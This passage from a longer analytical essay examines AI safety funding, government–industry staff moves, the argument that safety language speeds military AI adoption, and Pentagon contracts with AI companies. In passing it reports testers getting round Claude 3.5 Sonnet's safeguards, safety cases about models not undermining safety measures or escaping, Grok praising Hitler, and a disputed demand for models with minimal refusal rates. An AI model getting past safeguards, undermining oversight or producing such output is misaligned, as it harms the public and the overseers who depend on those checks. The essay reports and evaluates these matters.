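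Foundation for Freedom Online's main human example is Aviv Ovadya, an adviser on OpenAI's grants. The ten grants, of $100,000 each, paid for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. According to the foundation, Ovadya's ideas for Facebook included delaying Trump's posts by seven days or making people answer questions before reading them. The foundation calls this lobbying for censorship, but also describes the ideas as alternatives to banning Trump or restoring his account. It links Ovadya to a discredited dashboard of supposed Russian accounts through his fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, where the dashboard originated. The fellowship alone doesn't show that he worked on the dashboard. In its article, the foundation also doesn't identify any ChatGPT answer that changed because of the grants.

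The comparison with censorship still has some force. Testing whether a model will help with nerve agents restricts very little political speech, but officials who can run that test can also test a model's political answers. CAISI has already done so, reporting in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The finding may be accurate and useful, but a federal office was scoring political statements. That summer, Trump had also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". The clearest American steps in the direction the foundation fears therefore came from an administration that had promised to end censorship.

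### Money and staff

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for fellowships that placed people in congressional offices and federal agencies.

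Other donors work through smaller foundations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given to many safety groups, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, so the Foundation for Freedom Online is right that some people fund both a laboratory and the movement that criticises it. Their investments could make them less critical of Anthropic, though some of the groups Tallinn has supported, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt the work that makes his shares valuable.

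RAND is the one case where a public decision seems to have followed a grant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That December, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped to draft Biden's AI order, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The rule lasted less than 15 months, but California later adopted the same figure. The reported drafting is much better evidence than Max Katz's placement in a Senate office because it ties a grant's recipient to a particular text, but it doesn't show that the money changed the result. The Pentagon had been asking RAND for advice since the 1940s, and officials might have wanted the same rule without the grant.

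RAND's president, Jason Matheny, has ties to more of these institutions than almost anyone. He ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, then founded the Georgetown centre and worked in Biden's White House. While at RAND, he was also one of the first trustees of a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest over policy. Christiano, another of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US institute.

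Christiano's move is a fair way to check whether such ties soften a judgment. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that, in most cases, American testers got round the built-in safeguards they tried. The American institute had published an unflattering result about Anthropic while employing one of its former trustees. But the model was already on sale, and the report didn't stop the sales.

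Several other people have crossed between government and AI companies.

| Person | From | To | Decision known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | OpenAI's board, 2024 | None |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, 2025 | None |
| Tarun Chhabra | Biden's National Security Council | Anthropic, 2025 | None |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister who founded the AI Safety Institute | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, 2025 | None |
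| Michael Kratsios | The Pentagon, then Scale AI | Trump's science adviser, 2025 | None, though Scale became a CAISI partner |

Most of these people moved from government to a company, which is the more worrying direction for a testing body. An official who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to treat the company leniently long before it offers a job, and such leniency rarely leaves a written record. Making senior testers wait two years before joining a company they had tested would reduce the temptation, but it would also make recruitment harder for an office that already can't keep a director.

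## Does safety language help bring AI into the military?

Some of the agencies that help to test AI for dangers, including the Pentagon and the NSA, also buy it. Khlaaf and West see a closer connection between the two. They argue that the way AI companies and safety organisations talk about danger helps the armed forces adopt AI quickly, with weaker tests than other dangerous equipment has to pass. Their argument has four steps:

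1. Companies and safety organisations describe AI as a danger to human survival, on a par with nuclear weapons.
2. They tie the danger to a race with China, which democracies have to win.
3. The race makes delay look like the greatest risk, so the armed forces should adopt AI fast, even if it is unreliable.
4. Developers replace the tests that weapons and reactors must pass with looser ones that have the same names, so a poorly tested system looks safe.

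The people who warn about AI may not be the ones who call for its military use. A campaigner can believe that AI might kill everyone and want every army kept away from it, and an executive can cite China as a reason for military adoption without mentioning extinction. The claim that safety language helps bring AI into the military therefore needs evidence that the people who gave the warnings also called for adoption, or persuaded those who did.

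### How safe is safe enough

Safety engineers distinguish risk tolerance, how much harm a society or a person will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and West take their model for setting a threshold from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer. Starr had helped to develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. But even during the arms race with the Soviet Union, he held that experts in a democracy should only measure risks, and that the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept.

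Starr described two ways of counting harm. A societal system adds it up, so one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. An individual system counts the year as worse, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces relied too much on the societal system, and that democracies used both. Engineers now use "individual risk" for one person's yearly chance of death and "societal risk" for the chance of an accident that kills many people.

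*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. At that limit, a village of 1,000 people beside a reactor would lose one person every ten years on average, while a city of a million would lose 100 every year, even though each resident faces the same risk.

Starr also proposed a much lower target for designers. Khlaaf and West give it as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The same error appears in the abstract of Starr's own article, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated it in a 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Starr almost certainly meant 10⁻⁸, because Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*,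 recorded the target as 10⁻⁸ and remarked that it was 10,000 times lower than his upper limit.

The nuclear record shows less agreement on acceptable risk than Khlaaf and West suggest when they write that Cold War analysts "cemented societally accepted risk thresholds". Solomon and Nelson, writing for RAND, reviewed about 90 criteria from the previous ten years and found little consensus, with some differing by orders of magnitude. Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, wanted regulators to rely heavily on those companies' financial interest in avoiding damage to their own plants. The NRC didn't adopt numerical goals until 1983, about 25 years after the first American nuclear power station opened, and then only for a trial period, so it is hardly unusual that AI has no agreed number yet.

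The way the NRC set its goals better supports Khlaaf and West. It held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft and invited comments. It then decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million, 200 times stricter than the one suggested by Starr, an expert from the industry. No public body has yet done the same for AI that helps soldiers choose targets.

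### What a safety case proves

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Suppose an air force wants software to pick out missile launchers in drone video. Its safety case would specify the cameras, the weather, the terrain and what the operator does with each alert. It would also list the ways the software could fail and show how rare each failure would be. It would prove very little about whether the same software is safe to use over a crowded city.

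Khlaaf and West give an example of what this work is meant to catch. An Israeli algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but it didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Anyone listing the hazards of that particular use should think of children, but a general test of the algorithm's capability would not reveal the problem.

Engineers also quantify the argument, using four standard levels. A safety device may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than once in 10,000 at the highest. To show with 95% confidence that a device meets the highest level, a tester would need about 30,000 trials under realistic conditions without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%).

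AI companies use the term "safety case" differently from engineers. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target that has already been set. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats a safety case as a way to set the target for how well a model should resist misuse. Anthropic's policy uses "affirmative cases" to support claims about a model, for example that it will not try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object that the companies don't define "catastrophe" or specify how unlikely it has to be.

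The critics are right that safety language can mislead. A company could show convincingly that its model won't try to escape and still not know how often the model would mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. An official who saw the words "safety case" might assume that somebody had checked for that kind of error too.

To prove that the looser version replaced the stricter one, however, they would need to find a military programme that accepted the looser one. Their nearest example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study generative AI. They say it evaluated general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and ended by creating an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But they don't identify a safety organisation that recommended this. In 2023 the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial language models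 had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations, so the companies' vocabulary hadn't reassured every defence official.

### Who said there was a race

Leaders of AI companies have argued that democracies must stay ahead of their rivals in AI. In written testimony to the Senate in 2023, Dario Amodei predicted "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years, and said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both passages. Amodei went further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposing that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Sam Altman had argued in *The Washington Post* that summer that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one.

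In March 2025 the companies sent the White House their ideas for its AI Action Plan. Abiri shows how they used national security against regulation:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
- Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, with a national framework "focused on protecting national security".
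- Anthropic asked for the government to be able to test powerful models quickly. It also asked officials to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the race. It assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that speed makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that dropped a safeguard to get ahead might lose the advantage within a year or so. Abiri also finds that Chinese officials made a similar trade in 2023, when they dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release but kept strict rules on content.

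In their submissions, OpenAI and Google both used fear of China to ask for less regulation. This counts against David Sacks's theory, as does most of the industry's lobbying.

The barriers in Anthropic's request were mostly obstacles to federal agencies' own use of AI, including for national security, and the same submission urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up their research and buying. The request is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to abolish safety rules for developers. It is strong evidence for Khlaaf and West's argument, because a company known for its warnings about AI officially asked the military to adopt it faster, four months before the Pentagon gave the company a contract.

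The case against safety nonprofits is much weaker. Khlaaf and West repeatedly cite the same four articles for the race argument. Amodei co-wrote one and is the subject of another. Two researchers at a defence think tank wrote the third. The only author who leads a safety nonprofit is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wrote the fourth with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Hendrycks is a real example, though. In 2025 he and Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the military contractor Scale AI. They recommended that the United States secure its supply of drones and carefully bring AI into military command. They also opposed a crash programme to build superintelligence, because they expected rivals to sabotage it.

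Other people concerned about extinction attacked the idea of a race. Khlaaf and West cite some of them to support the claim that an AI arms race is misguided, including Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute answered Amodei's essay within weeks, arguing that a race to build something nobody could control was suicidal, whichever country won.

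### What safety groups asked of armies

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. In January 2015 it held one of the first large conferences on the dangers of advanced AI. That July it published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers signed, including Stuart Russell and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race was virtually inevitable.

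In 2017 the institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. The next year it organised a pledge never to take part in making lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders signed that too, although its parent company, Google, dropped its own pledge on weapons in 2025.

| Organisation | Position on military AI |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that attack people |
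| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Wants to halt the training of stronger models, by armies as well as companies |
| Center for AI Safety | Its 2023 statement doesn't mention military use, but its director favours careful adoption |
| Anthropic | Asked for faster adoption, with limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | Wants American AI to prevail over China's and works with the Pentagon |

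So the two companies in the table wanted to supply the military, while the two nonprofits with the clearest positions wanted to restrain it. Khlaaf and West use "AI technologists" for both companies and safety organisations, which obscures this difference. The campaign for a treaty has failed so far, as countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing to ban them. It would still be unfair to blame the campaigners for the weapons they tried to stop.

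A fairer complaint is that much of the movement has said little about the military AI already in use. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy judges an AI system's danger by how much compute went into training it. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and run them on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a leading data centre chip. There is also a Chinese dataset for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American destroyers. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute doesn't cover Ukraine's models or the Chinese dataset.

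Gupta and Reddie describe this as securitisation, in which talk of an existential threat justified exceptional controls on chips while surveillance and targeting systems received less attention. If they are right, safety advocates helped misdirect regulators, but that is different from bringing AI into the military. Ukraine adopted its models because Russia had invaded, and it would have wanted them even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

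### Did warnings persuade the Pentagon?

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium Magazine, that warnings about AI advertise its power. This version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone redefining safety. In his view, if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will "drive research and development for military purposes" instead of shutting AI down. He says it has done this with every important technology for a century. He expects the same researchers to move to military laboratories and continue their work.

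His evidence is that this has already happened once, with businessmen rather than generals. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared. Both agreed it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

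This is a serious point about the companies, because the warnings inspired some of their founders and the Pentagon now buys their models. But an army can want a program that summarises intelligence reports without believing in superintelligence.

The dates also make it hard to say that safety warnings started military adoption. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to search drone video with image recognition software. American drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. In his memorandum, Work also cited the need to keep an advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. Maven began more than five years before ChatGPT and six years before the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Pentagon had published a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and had been paying for AI research since the 1960s.

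Landau-Taylor's claim about the past century is also too strong. The United States began turning biology into weapons in 1943, but President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, and the country later joined a treaty banning such weapons. The weapons did come first, which gives Landau-Taylor some support, but the fact that a government gave them up also partly supports the campaigners.

Later events fit his prediction better. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. A year later President Trump started the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The government was plainly taking powerful AI seriously by then. But competition with China was a major reason for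 both initiatives, and safety advocates such as Tegmark had been arguing against such a race. Landau-Taylor himself notes that the movement is split between people who want to keep a Western lead and people who want a treaty. If officials listened only to the first group, the second group's warnings may have contributed little to either initiative.

### With safety language and without it

The best evidence that safety language can speed up adoption comes from the Biden administration. The national security memorandum of October 2024, which gave the AI Safety Institute its role in testing models, also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. In a speech the day the memorandum was released, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that officials who aren't confident a system is safe are slower to try it, and that the country couldn't risk the delay.

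Sullivan described an effect that Khlaaf and West worry about, but he presented it as a benefit. Whether the effect was bad depends on whether the confidence was justified. The White House published restrictions along with the memorandum, including a ban on using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. A pilot is reasonably more willing to fly an aircraft that has passed its inspections. But if the tests measure little of how a system performs in war, as Khlaaf and West argue of general evaluations, they make people more confident in the system without making it safer.

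The Trump administration has since pursued military AI adoption with much less talk of safety. The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy on January 9, 2026, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the change "a race" and justified it by the pace of commercial AI and the need to build on America's lead over its adversaries, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

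Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) In a speech three days later, he listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers the Pentagon would now treat as operational risks, and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of how fast its main projects put AI into use. In May 2025, he had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

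Khlaaf and West had predicted much of this in 2025. A defence secretary was using a race to justify less testing, and he openly accepted the risk. But he didn't need a looser definition of safety to do it. He told commanders that they could manage with less "alignment", a term he took from safety research. Adoption sped up when officials stopped promising safety, which suggests that it had not depended on that promise.

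The race argument mattered, and AI companies had spent years making it to Congress, the White House and newspaper readers. Hegseth could point to their products as proof that the technology was moving fast. It is harder to tell how much the companies changed his mind, because Work had made the same argument about adversaries in 2017, when Anthropic didn't exist and OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

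## What the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies say

The frontier AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, in the summer of 2025. OpenAI signed first, in June, and the CDAO announced all four awards on July 14. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks instead of answering one question. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said the technology would serve warfighting, intelligence and ordinary administration.

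The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same wording in its notices for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which signed for xAI. Each company would develop prototypes "to address critical national security challenges" in warfighting and office work.

OpenAI described its deal in milder terms than the Pentagon did. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the company gave health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence as examples, and talked of cutting "red tape and paperwork". The Pentagon's notice for the same agreement mentions warfighting. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the Pentagon's is broader, and the Pentagon had less reason to make the work sound harmless.

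### How a prototype agreement works

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules for how officials must compete, price and audit a contract. The four AI deals are prototype other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but exempt from some of those rules, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains. Congress meant such agreements to attract companies that avoided defence work because of the paperwork. The government and the company negotiate most of the terms, including who owns the results and how to settle disputes. The wording of each agreement therefore matters more than in an ordinary purchase, where standard clauses cover what the parties leave out.

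Federal procurement records classify both OpenAI (HigherGov, *HQ08832590012*) and Anthropic (HigherGov, *HQ08832590014*) as "non-traditional" suppliers. Both deals are exempt from the cost accounting standards that help auditors compare what a supplier charges with what it spends.

A successful prototype can lead to much more business. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype, as it did for these two, it may give the company a production contract without another competition once the work is complete. The first agreement may be worth more for the contracts that follow than for what it pays. It could also keep later rivals out, even without a safety law.

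The Pentagon and the companies change their agreements through numbered amendments, which can add tasks, money or time. One side proposes new text, the other comments, and both sign the version they settle on. By the end of March 2026, amendments had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027. An amendment can also turn an agreement to build prototypes into one to run them on classified networks, as happened with OpenAI in February 2026.

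### Information in both directions

The Intercept obtained parts of these agreements by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an AI safety group, helped with the lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages from the lawsuit, and LASST has put them on its website. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* describes LASST as the first nonprofit to bring lawsuits of this kind for the sake of safe development. LASST's role in exposing these contracts is evidence against the charge that safety groups are a front for the military or the AI companies.

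The pages cover the four original agreements and some later amendments, and the government blacked out much of the text. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon may give the companies test data drawn from its problems, "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give the Pentagon feedback on those plans, briefings on how their models perform, and projections of what comes next. Under its agreement, Google is to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI.

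This relationship is much closer than the one between a software company and an ordinary customer. Test data from real military problems would let a company improve its model on the tasks the Pentagon cares about, and a competitor without the data could not easily catch up. Advance knowledge of the Pentagon's plans would help a company decide what to build.

The companies' advice to the Pentagon creates a conflict of interest, since a company that sells AI will rarely advise its customer to buy less of it. Federal purchasing rules have long recognised this problem. In general, a company that writes the specification for a purchase can't then compete to supply it, unless it developed the product. Those rules don't cover prototype agreements, and commenting on a strategy is a smaller role than writing a specification. Even so, the provision for this advice is the closest thing in the contracts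 to regulatory capture. But the Pentagon is acting here as a customer, and customers aren't expected to be as neutral as regulators.

The companies also agreed to give briefings at technical meetings, and Google is to lead several seminars on using AI responsibly. Google also briefs the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do.

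The Pentagon hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That means officials try a model on a military problem and the company adjusts it to address any failures before the next attempt, so the military helps shape the models it buys.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The clauses that Biddle quotes are stronger evidence of the close cooperation than of those uses. They establish cooperation on warfighting, intelligence and autonomous systems, but none of them names a weapon, and an autonomous system can be unarmed, such as a supply truck. Goodfriend has better support for her point that companies which later announced "firm red lines"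 on autonomous weapons had already signed up in 2025 to work on autonomous systems.

### Paying companies to forecast danger

The clause most relevant to AI safety commits the companies to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict how future models might go wrong or help an enemy. The stated reason is that frontier laboratories "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", and the stated purpose is "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

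Under the contracts, part of what the Pentagon was buying was knowledge of AI's dangers. This is considerably better evidence that safety expertise helps a company sell to the military than the CDAO's praise for the companies' work on risk in its 2025 announcement, which may only have been politeness.

But a good safety record was evidently not a condition of the deal. xAI agreed to the same clause, and the Pentagon announced xAI's award six days after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. Google, which has warned about extinction much less loudly than Anthropic has, also agreed to the clause. The Pentagon offered all four companies the same contract ceiling, which would be odd if it had been rewarding them for their warnings.

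Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the clause. She told Biddle that the laboratories' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to stress an arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks", which suit the companies. She also thought companies had a conflict of interest in reporting the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessments.

Her second point is stronger, but it depends on whether the Pentagon also has the models tested independently. Drug companies test their own medicines, and this is tolerable because a regulator examines the results and can refuse approval. A company's forecast could similarly be useful alongside independent testing, but it would be a poor replacement, because a company that expects its next model to be unreliable in combat has a financial reason to play that down.

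The public knows little about the Pentagon's own tests of these models. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have plainly acknowledged that the CDAO would work with the four companies to understand how each tests its models. When he ran the centre, he said, he wouldn't reveal anything sensitive, but "I owe it to people to talk about this." None of the released clauses makes the companies' own forecasts a substitute for a test, though Hegseth's cuts to the independent weapons-testing office make it reasonable to worry that the Pentagon will rely too heavily on those forecasts.

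### OpenAI's amendment of February 27

Biddle found that later versions of the contracts added deliverables (things the companies had to provide). The government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidential business information.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to run the models on its classified networks. Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign without contractual limits on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached a deal, dated February 27, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

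OpenAI's amendment is the only agreement of this kind in the released files. It lets the company place its engineers in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components" to help government staff install and use its AI. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American military operations, such as Central Command in the Middle East.

The arrangement has precedent, since engineers from companies that make aircraft and radars have worked alongside troops for decades. But it means OpenAI's employees may be present where officers plan and direct a war, which would make it harder for the company to claim it doesn't know how the military uses its product.

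OpenAI has presented its security-cleared staff as one of its safeguards. An engineer at a command might well notice a forbidden use. But the public clause is about helping the customer use the system, and an engineer sent to help a commander may not be well placed to stop that use. The engineer would need the right to see how the model was being used, someone at OpenAI to report to, and protection if the commander objected.

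Such powers may be in a section of the amendment called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The title could refer to OpenAI monitoring the Pentagon's use of its models or to the Pentagon supervising OpenAI's system.

Biddle notes that none of the released documents about Google or xAI contains an oversight section. Those documents cover earlier work, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the companies' agreements on classified networks. The released documents are therefore not yet enough to conclude that Google and xAI accepted less oversight.

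OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* gives the company's account of the deal. It quotes some of the limits on surveillance and says the Pentagon plans a working group of frontier AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expects to take part. The company also hoped that its terms would "help create a pathway for other labs" to work with the Pentagon, which suggests it was not trying to be the only supplier.

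### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an amendment, numbered P00003, that widened the prototype agreement before the deal on classified networks. The deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". That is the most damaging phrase in the files, though it may not be in any signed contract.

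A refusal is a model's reply declining a user's request. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help ranking targets for drone strikes. A model with a minimal refusal rate would decline as rarely as possible.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that OpenAI agreed to this. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts, not drafts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to amendment P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the file was the final text, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version.

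Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the file. He promised a full account of the mistake but stopped answering. A few days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the government would supply the correct one, but did not say when.

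OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the company had "never agreed" to such language. He described the file as an earlier draft from the Pentagon. He said that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that the final agreement didn't include it. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

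Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's. Officials could truthfully say that no *active* contract contains the phrase even if OpenAI had signed a version with the phrase on February 6 and the two sides had replaced it on February 27. Evans ruled that out, so if the signed text did contain the phrase, OpenAI's statement would be plainly false, and a court could order the government to produce the document. That risk is some reason to believe the company. An agency could also easily release the wrong file from a series of similar drafts, although it is harder to explain why its lawyer then confirmed it.

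The signature page doesn't resolve the matter, because it establishes that OpenAI agreed to P00003 but not which text of P00003 it had in front of it. The signed text would settle the question in a minute, and either OpenAI or the Pentagon could ask to have it released. (The Intercept isn't a neutral party either. It has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and it disclosed this in its reporting.)

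Both sides agree that the Pentagon proposed the language, as OpenAI itself has said, and this is probably the more important fact. Officials wanted a written commitment that the model would rarely refuse them.

How alarming that is depends on what the model would otherwise refuse. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A more innocent reading is that ordinary chatbots refuse too many requests to be useful for military work. A bomb disposal officer needs answers about explosives, and an intelligence analyst has to read about torture and massacres. Anthropic had advertised the same quality in June 2025, when it said its Claude Gov models refuse less often when handling classified material. A company can train a model to refuse less and still forbid particular uses by contract, but the model itself will then no longer block a user who ignores the contract.

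The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

### Eight companies and three chatbots

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would run commercial AI on classified networks on a much larger scale. Whitford (2026), in *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*, counted seven companies that day. The Pentagon then added Oracle, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight:

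- SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The agreements cover networks at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. DW explains that these can hold information classified up to secret, the middle of the three main grades. According to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026), officials didn't disclose what the contracts were worth, when the models would arrive or which would come first. Whitford's source said the Pentagon had agreed to follow its existing policy on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' civil rights.

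In a letter to Hegseth that July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress knew hardly more than the public. Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

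Warren also asked why the list included Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia that had not yet released a model to the public, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her questions aren't evidence of favouritism. The award does complicate the idea that military contracts shut out newcomers, and it had no obvious connection to safety warnings.

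Warren quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying that the agreements would help the armed forces "maintain an unfair advantage". In September, Michael also became a vice chairman of the task force that oversees the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. He therefore wants the military to adopt the companies' models quickly and also helps to decide whether those companies are careful enough. This is a more direct conflict of interest than most of the ties between safety groups and government that critics complain about.

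For everyday work, the Pentagon has a separate website called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the site began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok on August 31, 2026, but the dispute with Anthropic had ended the plan to add Claude.

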